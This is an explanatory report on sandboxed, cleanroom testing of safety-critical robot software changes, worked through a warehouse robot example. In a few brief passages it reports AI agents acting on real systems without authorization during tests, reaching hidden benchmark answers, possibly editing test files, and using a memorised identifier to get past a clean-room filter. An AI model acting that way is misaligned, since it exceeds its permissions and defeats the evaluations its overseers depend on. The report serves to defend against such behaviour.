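# Cleanroom evaluation of safety-critical changes to robot software before deployment

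## What cleanroom evaluation means for robot software

Robots that work near people depend on software to avoid hurting them, and engineers change that software often. Cleanroom evaluation tests a changed version in an isolated environment before a robot runs it among people. There, the software can do no harm and nothing uncontrolled can influence the result.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot with an arm on a wheeled base carries boxes from the shelves to the packing tables at up to 1.5 metres per second, through aisles that workers also use. A neural network, the person detector, finds people in the camera images, and the protective-stop logic uses its output to halt the robot when a person comes too close. Engineers have retrained the detector on images from the night shift, when the light is poor. They have also rewritten the stop logic and cut the stop distance from 1.5 metres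 to 1.2, because the robot kept halting for workers who were only passing by. The new version runs without errors on an engineer's laptop. Should the robot be allowed to run it near people?

The laptop run cannot settle that. Neither can reading the code, because much of the detector's behaviour depends on numerical weights that were produced by training, not written by an engineer. Testing the new version in a busy aisle would give an answer, but it would put the workers at risk.

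Changes to robot software ordinarily require new tests. *Things that never happen keep happening* (2026), a case study by Fennec Engineering, which sells automated test cells, describes this at Amazon, whose Proteus robot drives among warehouse staff. After every revision of the detection software, engineers had to repeat the full set of tests or work out carefully which ones they could skip. Some test plans contained more than 60 tests, all performed by hand. Fennec has a commercial reason to emphasize the burden of manual testing, but the need to retest after each revision does not depend on its product.

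Embodied AI is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. In this report, a modification is any change to the software that determines what the robot does, whether to its code, settings, model weights or a skill module (an add-on that gives the robot one more ability, such as opening a drawer). Engineers make some modifications by hand, retraining produces others, and AI agents write some. Software is safety-critical if its failure can lead to injury or serious damage.

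### The layers of a robot's software

Robot software usually comes in layers, and a safety-critical change can be in any of them. *Technical Report of Mobile Manipulator Robot for Industrial Environments* (2026), which describes a real robot arm on a wheeled base, covers firmware, perception, and control and planning in separate parts.

Perception turns sensor data into a description of the robot's surroundings, such as where the shelves and people are. The retrained person detector belongs to this layer. Retraining can change many weights at once, so a network that has become better at dim images may have become worse at something nobody meant to affect, such as detecting a worker crouching behind a pallet. Engineers call it a regression when a new version fails at something the old version did correctly.

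Planning computes the robot's route and arm movements. Suppose an engineer changes the planner's code to lower the penalty for driving close to people, because detours slow the robot down. The robot then turns corners tightly where workers step out from between the shelves.

Motion control converts the plan into commands for the motors and brakes. A plausible change here is gentler braking, to keep boxes from sliding off the base. This also lengthens the robot's stopping distance, even though the change looks like it only concerns cargo handling.

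The safety controller is a separate device or program that slows or stops the robot regardless of what the planner has computed. In the warehouse, it contains the stop logic, and the modification lowers the threshold from 1.5 metres to 1.2.

The last two changes can together cause a collision, although each is tolerable without the other, at least for a worker who stands still. Suppose the brakes act 0.2 seconds after a standing worker comes within the stop distance. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers 0.3 metres in that time. Braking from speed v at constant deceleration a then takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 0.75 metres at the original 1.5 m/s². The robot needs 1.05 metres in total, so it stops short of the worker even with the new stop distance. With gentler braking at 1 m/s², it needs 1.425 metres. That fits within the old stop distance but exceeds the new one, so with both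 changes the robot hits the worker at about 0.67 metres per second.

A safety function, such as the protective stop, keeps a risk acceptable and runs through several layers. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) divides the stop function of a humanoid robot into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the warehouse, the person detector handles detection, the stop logic handles evaluation and the brakes handle reaction. A fault in any of them is enough to prevent the stop, so a good score for the detector alone is weak evidence that the robot will halt.

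The rules inside a safety layer can be very simple. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a separate safety system whose only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The design in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) has a slowdown distance, a stop distance, and a protective stop whenever the camera disconnects, since the camera is not safety-rated. The "safety shield" in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) is more elaborate. For each step of a planned movement, the shield also computes a braking manoeuvre along the same path. The robot carries out the step only if the shield can verify it together with the braking that would follow. Otherwise, the robot brakes along the last path that passed the check.

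Safety layers vary a good deal in how separate they are. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* documents a stop layer for ROS 2, a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. The monitor reads the sensors directly and bypasses the route planner. However, it runs on the robot's ordinary processor, and *Collision Monitor Node*, an older copy of the same page, warns that it has no hard real-time safety certification, meaning no certified guarantee that the stop arrives in time. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, add that a software stop is not an independent physical boundary if it waits behind the same blocked message queue as everything else.

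This kind of layer is also easy to change. In the demonstration from Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, the robot slows to 30 per cent of its speed when more than three sensor points fall inside a box in front of it. An engineer could raise that threshold from three to ten, to suppress false alarms from dust, by editing one number in a settings file. A worker's outstretched hand may then produce too few points to slow the robot.

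### Several meanings of "cleanroom"

In manufacturing, a cleanroom is a room with very few particles in the air, and a cleanroom test of a robot measures the particles the robot gives off. Fraunhofer IPA's *Qualification Certificate* (2025) for a KUKA robot arm records such a test. A robot could earn this kind of certificate and still collide with people. The benchmark in *Fraunhofer IPA develops standardized analyses for application-relevant criteria of humanoid robots* uses separate standards for the two issues: ISO 14644 for cleanroom suitability, and ISO 10218 and ISO TS 15066 for functional safety.

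Software engineers know the word "cleanroom" from Harlan Mills. In *Cleanroom Software Development*, Dyer and Mills (1981) borrowed it from hardware factories to name a method of writing software at IBM, meant mainly to keep defects from getting in at all. They also argued that developers who choose their own early tests know which parts of the program must work to pass, and can neglect the others. They therefore gave the testing to an independent group, hid the details of the design from it, and had it draw test cases at random from the expected use.

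*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes the mature method, in which programmers check their code by mathematical argument instead of debugging it, and testing then produces a statistical certificate of reliability. Mills and colleagues reported that the method found more than 90 per cent of defects before anyone ran the program, compared with the usual 60 per cent. Their method covers all of development, whereas cleanroom evaluation starts only once there is a finished version to test. But it keeps the idea that the people who write a program should not choose the tests that decide its release.

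Lawyers use "clean room" in another sense. One team studies a competitor's program and writes down what it does. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description, so that the company can show it copied nothing. Phoenix Technologies used this method to produce its version of IBM's BIOS, the start-up software of the early personal computer. The method protects against copyright claims but has no bearing on whether the new program is safe.

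The remaining sense is isolated testing, and its nearest established use concerns language models. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave AI agents medical questions and let them search the web for evidence. The reference answers came from published systematic reviews, which an agent could look up. In what the paper calls a clean-room setting, a filter removed those reviews from everything the search tools returned. Scores for factual quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.020 and 0.172 compared with unrestricted searching. That is a large drop, given that the best agent scored only 0.337 in the clean-room setting. At first, one model could still retrieve a review by sending the review's identifier, which it had memorised, to a literature database, and Jung and colleagues had to block this route.

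"Cleanroom evaluation" appears to have no standard definition for robots. Papers mostly use the term "sandbox", which has several meanings. Singh and colleagues explain that in computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may access. AI researchers apply the word to simulators, digital twins (virtual models linked to a physical machine) and supervised trials, while regulators use it for a legal arrangement that allows limited experiments. *Systematic Evaluation of Sandboxed Software Deployment for Real-time Software* (2016) used it for the isolated packages in which software ran on board a self-driving heavy vehicle, rather than for a test environment, and found that the packaging made no significant difference to performance.

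Singh and colleagues propose a narrower definition of "sandbox" for AI: a controlled, instrumented environment for testing under bounded risk, where testers can isolate and monitor the system, intervene, and preserve the evidence. This report uses the word in much the same sense, to mean an isolated test environment that limits what the tested system can reach and records what it does. Cleanroom evaluation means testing a frozen version of the software in a sandbox whose contents are known, with tests that its developers did not tune it on.

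Each part of that definition matters in the warehouse. If an engineer adjusts the stop distance halfway through the tests, the earlier results are for a different program. If nobody knows which map or camera driver the sandbox contained, nobody can repeat a failure or trust a pass. And if engineers retrain a detector until it recognises every dummy in the test hall, it may not recognise much else.

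### Keeping harm in and outside influences out

Physical cleanrooms can use air pressure to keep contamination out or in. A chip factory keeps the pressure high so that any leak blows outward and dust stays out, while a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses keeps it low so that a leak draws air inward and the virus stays in. Robot software needs both kinds of protection at once, so the threat model of Singh and colleagues covers both outward harm and corruption of the test apparatus.

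Harm is the more obvious concern. The testers do not yet know whether the new stop logic works, and to find out they have to create situations in which its failure would injure someone. They can simulate the worker and the robot, but if the test computer shares a network and login credentials with the live warehouse, a command meant for the simulated robot may reach a real one. Tests with real motors also need a physical barrier and an emergency stop that does not rely on the software under test. Singh and colleagues sketch such an arrangement for a warehouse arm on wheels, with a separated network, a guarded work area and a relay that trips when contact exceeds the permitted limit.

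Outside influences are harder to notice because they make the result wrong without damaging the robot. If a tester moves a dummy into the robot's path by hand and the robot stops, the tester records a pass, but the detector may have missed the dummy and detected the tester. Fennec Engineering reports this problem from the manual tests of Proteus, where the person holding the test object appeared in the robot's field of view. Testers could also place objects only approximately by hand, so the tests never probed detection at its actual limits.

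Less visible conditions can also make the two versions' results differ. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, counts the state before the test as part of the test case. That state includes the robot's starting position, its estimate of that position, the map, the system configuration and the surroundings. If the old version of the warehouse software ran with yesterday's map and the new version with today's, a difference in their results may come from the map.

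The tests can leak too. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software, had to discard its first run after an audit found that the agents could access hidden answers and reference solutions. Later runs put each agent in a container without those files but with network access, and the paper claims only file-system isolation. The warehouse equivalent would be an AI agent that could read the test scenarios while rewriting the robot's stop logic. The robot might then stop correctly in all of those scenarios but fail in a new one.

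Isolation can also make a test less realistic. The warehouse robot normally takes its orders over a crowded wireless network. If the sandbox replaces that network with a clean recording, the test gives the same result every time, but under conditions the robot will seldom meet. Singh and colleagues therefore treat repeatability inside the sandbox and agreement with the real deployment as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

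Testers move toward real conditions in stages, usually starting in simulation with a modelled robot in a modelled warehouse. In software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, the real control software runs against the simulated robot and its surroundings. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, engineers connect real controllers, sensors or motors to a simulation of the rest of the system. They then run a supervised trial in the real warehouse, with restrictions on what the robot may do, before moving to ordinary use under continued monitoring. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) likewise describes a typical first phase that uses none of the target hardware.

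According to Singh and colleagues, the steps come in this order because each one drops an assumption that the previous one relied on and introduces a new risk. For example, a delayed message may corrupt the simulated state in a software-in-the-loop (SIL) test, but in a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test it can reach a powered motor.

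## How the isolated test environment is built

A test environment consists of more than a simulator or a fenced-off hall. Singh and colleagues break it down into eight components and write it as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For the warehouse robot, the components could look like this in a test where the real robot drives towards a dummy:

| Component | In the warehouse test |
|---|---|
| U, system under test | The retrained person detector and the new stop logic, in the exact version meant for release |
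| E, environment | A test hall with shelves, dim lights and a dummy on a motorised rail, plus a program that imitates the warehouse's order system |
| B, boundary | A fence around the hall and a network with no connection to the live warehouse |
| C, controllable inputs | The dummy's path and posture, the light level, and delays that the testers add to messages |
| M, monitors | A tracking system that measures the true distance between robot and dummy, and logs of detections, stop commands and brake responses |
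| I, interventions | An emergency stop, and a relay that cuts motor power if the robot crosses a line on the floor |
| A, evidence records | The logs, together with the software versions, settings and camera calibration |
| R, residual risk | Whatever the test leaves open, such as workers who are half hidden behind the boxes they carry |

The testers have to decide where the system under test (U) ends and the environment (E) begins, and a mistake there can hide a collision. Suppose a release contains both a new stop distance and gentler braking that is too weak for it. If the testers first run the test in simulation and treat the brakes as part of E, with the original deceleration, the simulated robot stops in time but the real one hits the dummy. The simulation is accurate for the old brakes, but it misses the collision because the testers left a changed part out of U.

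Singh and colleagues also distinguish the inputs that testers could vary from the cases they run. If a rail can move the dummy at any speed up to 2 metres per second but the testers use only one speed, the other speeds are part of the residual risk, as are postures that the dummy cannot take.

### Digital containment

Digital containment limits what the tested software can reach through computers and networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies how AI models are isolated during testing along three axes: the tools a model may use, the host computer and the network. Robot software needs limits on all three, counting robot commands as tools.

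Testers commonly put the software in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and restricts its view of the host machine. Unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the host's operating system kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) examines how programs in separate containers still interfere with each other through data structures in that kernel, even when each has its own allotment of resources. A second simulation that writes many files on the same host might therefore delay the robot's stop command, and the testers could mistake the delay for a fault in the new version. To reduce the risk of a program escaping its container, Singh and colleagues recommend withholding administrator rights from the container and keeping the host patched, but unknown kernel flaws and configuration mistakes could still allow an escape.

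Running software in a container does not by itself cut it off from the network. Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, ran driving software in containers that communicated over the host's network. That was reasonable for measuring speed, but in a sandbox the same setting could let the tested software reach anything the host can reach. Testers should block outgoing connections by default and permit only those the test requires.

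Programs that use the robot middleware ROS 2 normally discover each other automatically if they share a network and a domain number, so a simulated robot's drive command could reach a real robot. Giving the simulation a different domain number prevents this, but someone could change the setting back, so a separate network is safer. If the test needs a connection to real hardware, Singh and colleagues suggest that the connection accept only commands on an approved list.

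The warehouse robot logs in to a server that assigns its orders, and an exact copy of its software may include the login key. With that key and a network connection, a simulated robot could accept real orders that no physical robot would carry out. The test copy should have a short-lived key that works only on the imitation server. According to *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), a post by the email-security vendor Paubox, UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI models had acted on real systems during tests, after similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

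### Physical containment

Tests with real motors take place in a guarded cell, where a switch on the gate cuts motor power when someone opens it. Testers can also limit the energy in the cell by running the robot slowly. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so if the loaded warehouse robot weighs 200 kilograms, it carries 225 joules at 1.5 metres per second but only 9 joules at 0.3. Low speed is sensible for the first runs, but it can hide a stop logic that reacts too late. At 0.3 metres per second, with the original brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the robot stops within 9 centimetres, so it would avoid hitting the dummy even if the stop logic reacted at 20 centimetres instead of 1.2 metres. Full-speed runs are therefore also necessary, with a dummy and no people in the cell.

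A robot can still have stored energy after its power is cut. For example, an arm holding a box overhead may drop when its motors lose power, unless brakes lock the joints. Singh and colleagues list such energy paths among the risks an interlock can miss.

The emergency stop must work even if the tested software has frozen, so the stop command cannot travel through that software's message queue. In ROS 2, a component called the executor decides which waiting task a program runs next. The simplest executor finishes each task before starting another. If a stop message arrives while the program is analysing a camera image, the program will not handle it until the analysis is finished.

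With its original brakes, the warehouse robot needs 1.05 metres of the new 1.2-metre stop distance. The remaining 0.15 metres mean that at full speed it must start braking within 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds under the old stop distance. An image analysis that delays the stop message by 0.2 seconds would have been harmless before the modification but now causes a collision.

Better scheduling shortens the wait for a stop command, but the stop still depends on the software being tested. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling for Periodic Tasks* (2024) aims for a scheduler in which an urgent task waits for at most one less urgent task. If that one task hangs, the urgent task waits forever, so a fault that the testers are looking for could prevent them from stopping the robot. A wired emergency stop avoids this because it works without sending a message to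 the tested software. Its button opens a relay that cuts motor power and lets the spring-loaded brakes close.

*Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a safety monitor on the robot's own chip, in a partition with its own share of the hardware. The monitor directly controls the motor power, the brakes and the emergency stop circuit. If the control software stops sending a regular signal, the monitor overrides the motors, and an operator must confirm before the robot can resume. However, the paper measures only the timing of the control loop and leaves systematic fault tests to future work. The monitor also shares a chip with the software it supervises, so a chip failure could affect both. It is therefore more useful alongside a wired stop than in place of one.

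The emergency stop should have its own tests. Singh and colleagues ask for a record of what triggered it, how quickly the relay responded and the motors' final state under load. They also want testers to deliberately send outdated and late commands, and to check that the robot does not regain unsafe control when it recovers.

### Frozen versions and fresh environments

Containment protects people and live systems. To make sure the test result applies to the software that is released, testers first freeze the version under test and compute a hash of every file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and with a modern hash function, any change to the file practically always produces a different string. If the tested and released stop logic have the same hash, they are the same program.

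The hashes must cover the code, the detector's weights, the file that contains the stop distance, the map, the container image and the simulator, because all of these can affect the outcome. The simulator's default settings, for example, may change from one version to the next.

The tests must also start from a clean environment. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, used in a benchmark of 500 programming tasks for AI agents. Each agent works in its own container. When it finishes, the evaluators apply only its code changes to a fresh container, so leftover files and altered settings cannot affect the score. They then restore all test files to their original state, in case the agent has edited them, and run the tests. They also remove any project history later than the task, because it could contain the solution.

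The procedure suits the warehouse robot whether an AI agent or an engineer wrote the modification. An engineer may have switched off a camera check on the development machine while looking for a bug and forgotten to turn it back on. The new version works on that machine but fails on a robot where the check is on. Applying only the submitted changes to a clean copy exposes this problem. An engineer may also have loosened a test so that it accepts a stop 2 centimetres from the dummy instead of 10, which restoring the test files reverses.

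When building the benchmark, Chen and colleagues ran the relevant tests five times and discarded tasks with unstable results. They did this with the original code and a known correct solution, before testing any agent's work, so instability pointed to a bad test. With a robot, the instability may itself be the defect. If the new version fails to stop for the dummy in one run out of five, that failure is important, and the testers should not discard the test until they have shown that the equipment caused the difference.

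Each run should also start from a clean state, so that one test cannot affect the next. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, describes isolated environments that can give every test case its own files. Hardware is harder to reset, because a new container does not change brake temperature, battery charge or settings stored in a motor controller. Testers have to restore these, or at least measure them, before each run on a real robot.

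Isolating the test environment would not help if the developers knew the tests and tuned the robot to them, so evaluators withhold some cases, as the independent testing group did in the cleanroom method of Dyer and Mills. In the warehouse, the developers might know that the tests include crouching workers but not where the workers crouch or how they are lit. If a developer sees the details of a failed case and fixes the failure, the evaluators need a new held-out case to replace it.

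Singh and colleagues recommend using private or rotating test cases and separating the people who build the system from those who judge it. They concede that secrecy conflicts with repeatability, because an outsider cannot repeat a test without seeing it. Evaluators can partly resolve this by publishing a hash of the secret cases before the test and giving the cases to an outside reviewer afterwards, who can then check that nobody changed them.

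### Does isolation change the timing?

If the container slowed the robot's software, a test inside it would give the wrong stopping distance. *Systematic Evaluation of Sandboxed Software Deployment for Real-time Software* investigated this in 2016 for a self-driving Volvo truck and Docker, a widely used container system. On a desktop computer, the researchers ran a program in 100 time slots a second. It calculated digits of pi for 80 per cent of each slot and then slept. They ran it with and without a container, on an ordinary Linux kernel and on one with PREEMPT_RT, a modification that lets urgent tasks interrupt most kernel work.

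The container accounted for about 0.01 per cent of the variation in timing, and the kernel for about 7 per cent. On the ordinary kernel, the program overran its deadline by roughly 10 per cent on average. A second program, which saved camera images to disk, also ran about equally well with and without the container but somewhat worse on the real-time kernel.

The researchers then repeated the pi test on the truck's computer, with the real-time kernel and the self-driving software running alongside. On average, the program met its deadline both with and without the container. Its timing was slightly less regular in the container, with a standard deviation 20 microseconds higher. The paper reports an effect size of 0.5041 and calls it medium. If the figure is η², as labelled, the container accounted for half of the variation, which is a large effect. The difference in timing is still tiny,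 since the warehouse robot travels only 0.03 millimetres in 20 microseconds. A more serious limitation is that the test program had no part in driving the truck. The study also did not examine communication between containers on different computers.

The real-time modification has been part of standard Linux since 2024. Later studies have tested more realistic software. Betz and colleagues divided a complete self-driving system among eight containers and had it drive a simulated route in Tokyo. On one computer, the mean delay from sensor to control command was 195 milliseconds without containers and 179 with them. On another, it was 259 without and 244 with. The longest delay on the first computer fell from 1,438 milliseconds without containers to 554 when all the software ran in a single container. The containers were barely isolated, since they had no limits on processor use and shared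 the host's network, so these results do not show that isolation speeds software up. The researchers had also removed all other traffic from the simulation.

*Virtualization & Microservice Architecture for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) found that containers and virtual machines both lost up to 5 per cent of processor, memory and network performance. Disk operations lost more, 5 to 15 per cent in containers and up to 35 per cent in virtual machines. A sandbox that records several camera streams writes a lot of data to disk, so the recording could slow the system it is meant to observe.

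Other programs on the same chip can disturb the timing too. Yen and colleagues measured a robot arm whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second. When perception software and other work ran alongside it, cycle length deviated from normal by up to 321.5 microseconds. When the control loop had its own partition of the hardware, the largest deviation was 32.8 microseconds.

The container is a minor concern as long as the test computer has the same kernel, scheduling settings and workload as the robot. The testers should also time the whole chain from sensing to actuation, rather than just one program. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes research on ROS 2 as concentrating on this delay. In the warehouse, this means measuring from the moment the dummy comes within the stop distance to the moment the brakes act. If that takes more than 0.3 seconds,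 the original 0.2 plus the 0.1 in reserve, the robot hits the dummy.

### What an outsider needs to repeat the test

Singh and colleagues divide the evidence into six classes of records. For the warehouse robot, an outsider would need at least the following:

- Scenario records contain every test case, with the dummy's path, the light level and the random seed, which is the number a simulator starts from when it generates random variations. They also show which planned cases the testers did not run.
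- Platform records identify the apparatus: the hashes of the software, weights, settings and map, the versions of the simulator, kernel and firmware, and the camera calibration.
- Execution records hold the sensor data, detections, commands and brake responses with their times, as well as every human intervention.
- Ground-truth records give the dummy's actual position, from a source other than the robot's own detector, and the measurement error.
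- Perturbation records include the scripts that delayed messages or blocked a camera, and the times at which they did so.
- Governance records state who approved the test, what counted as a pass and what the organisation decided afterwards.

Gaps in the test environment's records can change what a result means. If the platform records are incomplete, the effect of a different scheduler setting may be mistaken for an improvement in the detector. Without ground truth, testers can only check the detector against its own output, and a worker it never detected won't appear in the log. The records must also include failed and discarded runs, since 50 successful stops in 60 attempts is a different result from 50 in 50.

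The tracking system's clock must also match the robot's. If it is 50 milliseconds ahead, the calculated position at full speed is wrong by 7.5 centimetres, which is half of the robot's 15-centimetre margin.

Even with complete records, a second laboratory will rarely get identical numbers, because motors, brakes and some graphics-processor calculations vary from run to run. The testers should therefore decide in advance how much difference they will accept, such as 2 centimetres in the stopping position. If they later use footage from the live warehouse, they must also protect the workers in it by blurring faces or restricting access.

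Under Singh and colleagues' rule, a claim is no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so more runs cannot make up for a missing record. If nobody saved the camera calibration, an outsider cannot learn from ten thousand more simulated stops whether the real camera judged the distance correctly.

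## Deciding what a modification can affect and what must be tested again

Repeating every test after every modification is safe but slow, so engineers use change impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), an industrial case study of engineers' views, defines this analysis as identifying either the possible consequences of a change or what else must change to make it work. It adds that this is often difficult because safety-critical systems are large and complex.

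Testers lose some time if the analysis selects a test that the modification could not have affected, but if it leaves out a test that the new version would have failed, the fault may reach the warehouse. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016), which concerns a programming language used in safety-critical software, therefore recommends erring towards too many tests.

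### Tracing the effects of the new person detector

The engineers first list everything that differs between the old and new releases. For the warehouse robot, they expect new detector weights, new code for the stop logic and a stop distance of 1.2 metres instead of 1.5. They then compare the hashes of all files and find a difference they would have missed if they had written the list from memory. The library that runs the network on the robot's processor is a newer version, because someone updated it on the training computer.

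They then trace what depends on each item. Data dependencies are the easiest to find, since engineers can follow a value from the program that produces it to the programs that read it. Suppose the detector gives each possible person a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the stop logic ignores scores below 0.5. If the retrained detector gives the same people slightly lower scores, the robot will no longer stop for those whose scores fall below 0.5. The route planner also uses the scores to slow the robot near people, so the retraining affects that behaviour too.

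Tracing the data does not reveal dependencies through timing and shared hardware. Suppose the detector and the route planner take turns on one processor, and the camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds. The old detector needs 60 milliseconds per image and the new one needs 90. In an empty aisle, the planner needs only 5, so the processor keeps up. The stop command arrives 30 milliseconds later than before, which is within the robot's 100-millisecond reserve at the new stop distance.

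In a busy aisle, the planner needs 20 milliseconds to find a way around people. The processor now receives 110 milliseconds of work every 100 milliseconds. If the software queues images instead of discarding old ones, the delay grows by 10 milliseconds with each image. After 0.7 seconds, the delay has used up the reserve and the robot brakes too late.

A review of the stop logic would not find this fault, because the load from the detector and the planner causes it. A test with one dummy in an otherwise empty hall would also miss it, as would a test on a faster computer. Singh and colleagues warn that simulators can also hide timing faults if their clocks have no jitter (irregular delays).

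Next, the engineers identify which hazards and safety functions the change could affect through these effects. The obvious hazard is that the robot drives into a worker. If the arm also halts when the detector finds someone within its reach, that safety function depends on the new weights too. A false detection may also make the robot brake hard and throw a box off its base.

Finally, they choose the tests. The result could look like this:

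| What the analysis found | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| New detector weights | Repeat all detection tests, in good and dim light, with standing, crouching and half-hidden dummies |
| Different confidence scores | Test the detector together with the stop logic, the planner and the arm's stop function |
| Higher processor load | Measure the delay from detection to braking on the robot's own computer, with the planner busy |
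| New stop logic and stop distance | Repeat the stops at full speed with the heaviest permitted load |
| New library version | Run the old weights with the old and new library and compare the scores |
| No link to the battery charger, which has its own controller | Skip the charging tests |

For ordinary code, a tool can select some of the tests to repeat. It records which functions each test executes, and when an engineer changes a function, it selects every test that executed it. It also has to follow dependencies between functions. In an example from *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada*, a change to the function Zero or Succ may affect a third function, One. However, the record of executed functions doesn't include processor load, so the tool would not use it to select the busy aisle test.

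### Why tracing fails for a retrained neural network

Tracing works well for modular code, whose parts have few connections. If the function that checks the stop distance never reads the battery level, an engineer can change the battery display without repeating every stop test, as long as the timing stays the same.

Each image normally passes through all of a neural network's layers, so every detection test uses most of the weights. If the weights change, a tool that selects tests by what they execute would select every detection test.

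A toy detector with two weights shows how a regression can arise. It scores each object as 0.5c + 0.5h, where c is the object's contrast with the background and h is its apparent height, both between 0 and 1. It classifies anything that scores at least 0.5 as a person. A standing worker in dim light, with c = 0.1 and h = 0.8, scores 0.45, so the detector misses them. Retraining on night images changes the formula to 0.3c + 0.7h. The same worker now scores 0.59, so the detector finds them.

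A worker crouching in good light, with c = 0.8 and h = 0.3, used to score 0.55. With the new weights, they score 0.45, so the detector now misses them. The engineers only wanted to improve detection at night, but both workers' scores depend on the same two weights.

A real detector can have millions of weights, and engineers usually cannot say what each one measures. For a small weight change Δw, the score s of an image x changes by approximately ∇s(x)·Δw, where ∇s(x) lists how sensitive the score is to each weight. This product is rarely zero, so retraining on one group of images also shifts the scores of others. Most of these shifts are harmless, but even a small one can change the outcome for an image whose old score was close to the threshold of 0.5. Testers can run the old and new detectors on the same recordings and look first at people that only the old one found.

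Retraining only the last layer can still change any of the detector's scores, because they all depend on that layer. A more effective design keeps the old detector running beside the new one and stops the robot if either finds a person. The robot still stops for everyone the old detector would have found, as long as the timing and the stop rule have not changed. However, it also stops for both detectors' false alarms, and running two networks takes more processor time, which is already short in the busy aisle.

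Impact analysis is still useful for a retrained detector because it identifies the other functions that rely on the detector. But it gives testers little reason to skip any of the detection tests.

### When an unchanged safety controller narrows the retest

One reply is that a worse detector might not be dangerous if a separate safety controller stops the robot anyway. Suppose the robot also had a safety-rated laser scanner, wired to a relay that cuts motor power when anything enters a fixed zone. If the scanner alone could prevent every collision, the engineers would only have to show that the new software cannot interfere with it. They could then treat the detector as a convenience that prevents unnecessary stops.

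This argument does not apply to the actual release, which changes the stop logic and feeds it the retrained detector's output. Even with a laser scanner, the argument would hold only if the scanner and its settings were unchanged and the scanner did not depend on the detector's camera or processor. The new software would also have to be unable to mute the scanner, shrink its zone or restart the robot while someone is inside the zone.

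*Safe-ROS* shows how difficult it is to separate a safety system from the normal control system. Its design calls for the two to be independent, built differently and kept apart. In the prototype, the safety program runs in Java outside ROS, while the normal control system uses Python and C++, so one programming error is less likely to affect both. However, because resources were limited, the researchers ran both on the same computer with the same laser sensor. A faulty sensor could give both systems wrong data, and an overloaded processor could delay both.

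An unchanged controller can also become inadequate when something else changes. Gentler braking, for example, lengthens the stopping distance, which can make the scanner's zone too small. The scanner must also cover the area where the hazard occurs. A scanner mounted at ankle height may detect a worker's legs in front of the base but not a hand beneath the robot's raised arm.

The engineers also need to know how often the controller will have to act. Suppose the robot meets workers 100 times a day, and the old detector leaves one of those encounters to the scanner. If the scanner fails once in 100,000 demands, the robot is expected to have one collision every 100,000 days. If the new detector leaves ten encounters a day to the scanner, that becomes one every 10,000 days. A fleet of 1,000 robots would then have a collision every 10 days on average, instead of every 100. The scanner is as reliable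 as before, so the engineers would notice the problem only by testing the detector.

### What static analysis and formal proof can settle

Static analysis can find some faults by examining code without running it. For example, it can list every place that uses the stop distance, including a forgotten copy of the old value in the arm's code. It can also find inputs for which a rule does something unexpected.

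Suppose the new stop logic sets the speed to zero if the distance is less than 1.2 metres and otherwise passes on the planner's speed. When a depth camera cannot measure a distance, its software may return NaN ("not a number"). Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, the comparison "NaN is less than 1.2" is false, so the robot keeps driving. Tests that use only numeric distances would not reveal this fault, however many were run.

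The engineer can reverse the rule so that it passes on the planner's speed only if the distance is at least 1.2 metres, and otherwise sets the speed to zero. The property to prove is that for every distance d and planned speed v, the output is zero unless d ≥ 1.2 is true. If d ≥ 1.2 is true, the property requires nothing, and otherwise the rule sets the output to zero, so the property holds for every possible input, including NaN.

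*Safe-ROS* contains two proofs of this kind. The first is about the program that passes the planner's speed commands to the motors. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that this program sends only zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

The second proof concerns the safety program that requests the stop. The researchers used a model checker, which checks every possible execution of a program. They verified the formula G(too_close → F stopped), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula means that whenever the program registers that an obstacle is too close, it later registers that the robot has stopped.

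"Eventually" does not set a deadline, so a robot that stopped only after hitting the worker would still satisfy the formula. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that their model checker could not express explicit time limits. They also replaced the laser data with true-or-false inputs, so neither proof shows that the robot notices the obstacle. The Dafny proof covers a model of the program, but the robot runs a Python version, so a mistake in translation could invalidate the result.

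The researchers therefore also tested the system in simulation and on a real robot. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles towards the robot as it drove, and it stopped whenever it detected one within the safety threshold. They caution that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped beside another hazard.

For the warehouse release, a proof could replace many tests of the stop rule's logic, and a tool could recheck the proof after every code change. Detection and timing still need tests. A comparable proof for the detector is much harder because nobody has precisely defined what a crouching worker looks like in pixels.

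### What standards and laws require after a modification

None of the main standards and laws that apply to modified robot or vehicle software requires testing in an isolated environment before release. They differ on which changes need a new assessment and who must carry it out.

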